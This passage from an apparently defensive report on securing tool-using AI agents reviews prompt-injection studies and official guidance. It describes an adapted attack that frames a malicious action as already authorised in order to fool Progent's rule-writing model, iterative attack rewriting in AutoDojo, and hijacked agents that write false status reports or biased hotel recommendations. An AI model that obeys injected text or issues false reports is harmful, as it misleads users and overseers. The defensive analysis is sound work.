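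Narisetty and colleagues tested an attack adapted to one defence, Progent. They targeted the language model that updates Progent's rules during a task, using injected text that described the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get that model to permit it. They used Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran the whole study three times.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
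|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Task success under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one. That could mean Progent is hard to beat, but Narisetty and colleagues suggest the polite wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. They used one attack template and a small sample of tasks, and their results have not been peer reviewed. They also work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools of this kind. Still, the result differs from that of *The Attacker Moves Second*, where adapted attacks broke most of the defences. Many of those defences were designed to recognise malicious text, whereas an attacker facing Progent also has to find a call that the rules allow.

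With Progent, task success fell by 18 percentage points in this test. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task because a model kept writing and updating rules. Larkmoor wrote its rules by hand, so it avoids those calls and has no rule-writing model for an attacker to manipulate.

Neither study tested a current frontier model. The tests of Skilder included newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but used fixed scenarios. Better models may resist more attacks, but in 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. This is because a weak model often fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Larkmoor therefore has to test with the model it uses.

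Larkmoor can also make its own test attacks stronger. *AutoDojo* (2026) has Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each injected text over six rounds, showing it the five best candidates so far. Larkmoor could do the same and also give the attacking model the role table. Narisetty and colleagues name an attack confined to permitted tools as their next experiment, which is the most useful one for a company whose limits already block forbidden calls.

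### Harm that stays within the role

In the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, all the attacks that got past task-bound permissions came from a single task. The agent had to write a status report about pressure readings, and the injected instructions were to write a false one. The agent had permission to write that report, so no check on tools, files or recipients could have blocked it. The larger model wrote the false report in all 12 runs.

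Refund limits have the same weakness. A support agent that may refund up to $500 can still refund $400 to someone who is owed nothing. The AgentDojo paper gives an example that involves no wrong action. A user asks for a hotel recommendation, and text in one hotel's listing leads the agent to recommend that hotel.

Limits on a tool's arguments and on how often the agent can call it reduce the possible loss. If each refund is at most $500 and the agent may make ten a day, it can lose at most $5,000 a day, or $25,000 between checks if staff check the accounts every five days. A lower limit reduces the possible loss but sends more legitimate refunds to a person. An attacker can stay just below every limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of two main gaps in current systems.

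Making actions reversible gives people time to notice a mistake. Larkmoor could hold each weekly report for an hour before sending it, much as Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. An hour's delay matters little for a weekly report, but it helps only if someone or something checks the report during that hour. Once the report is sent, Larkmoor can only issue a correction.

To guard against false reports, Larkmoor can have ordinary software copy the forecast figures directly from the results folder, so that the agent writes only the commentary. Another program can reject commentary containing any number that isn't in the forecast. Neither measure would stop the agent from calling a sharp fall in demand "stable".

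A person reviewing the agent's actions could catch that. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a rule under which a person reviews the most serious actions, and also less serious ones once the agent has read untrusted text. The rule reduced the harm that remained under task-bound permissions by 62%, but it required 0.57 approvals per ordinary task. The simulated reviewer initially caught 90% of bad requests, far more than the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment.

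Approval works badly as the only protection. Even if a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each bad request, an agent that makes 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9²⁰). In the simulation without other limits, a hijacked model always got approval for a severe action eventually. When software refused everything after the first request, it got such approval in 17.3% of runs. Larkmoor should therefore limit how many times an agent may ask.

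### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The document discusses five groups of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

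In its announcement, CISA says organisations should not give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Larkmoor's evidence that it follows this advice is its inventory and the results of the direct test. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, each agent should have its own identity, and systems should authenticate it continuously. Larkmoor can show its four agent accounts, the separate account for jobs, and the time each system takes to reject a revoked identity.

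Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes a call for a central policy decision on each action. The gateway's log can show these decisions if it records permitted calls as well as refusals. Actions inside a job bypass the gateway, however, so Larkmoor also needs the cloud provider's logs. TechInformed reports that the agencies want lists of approved tools, readable logs of tool use, and records of changes to identities and privileges. An auditor could use these to check who approved a new permission and whether anyone repeated the tests afterwards.

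The agencies also advise organisations to favour reversibility and containment over efficiency while standards are developing. ASD's ACSC (2026) recommends starting with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually. Kovalsky calls knowing an agent's reach a federal requirement, but CISA presents the guidance as recommendations in its announcement.

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). A company that has timed its procedure for revoking an agent's access will know whether it can cut the agent off quickly in such an incident.

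OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has a separate top-ten list of risks for agentic applications, including tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege. Testers can use the list to check whether they have overlooked a type of attack. It does not specify how many trials to run or what failure rate is acceptable, so the company has to set both.

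US officials disagree about how much human review agencies can sustain. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports a discussion in which Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a person must always stay involved. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep someone involved at every step after staff cuts, and preferred tighter privileges with continuous monitoring. He also said he would not give an agent his own privileges or roles.
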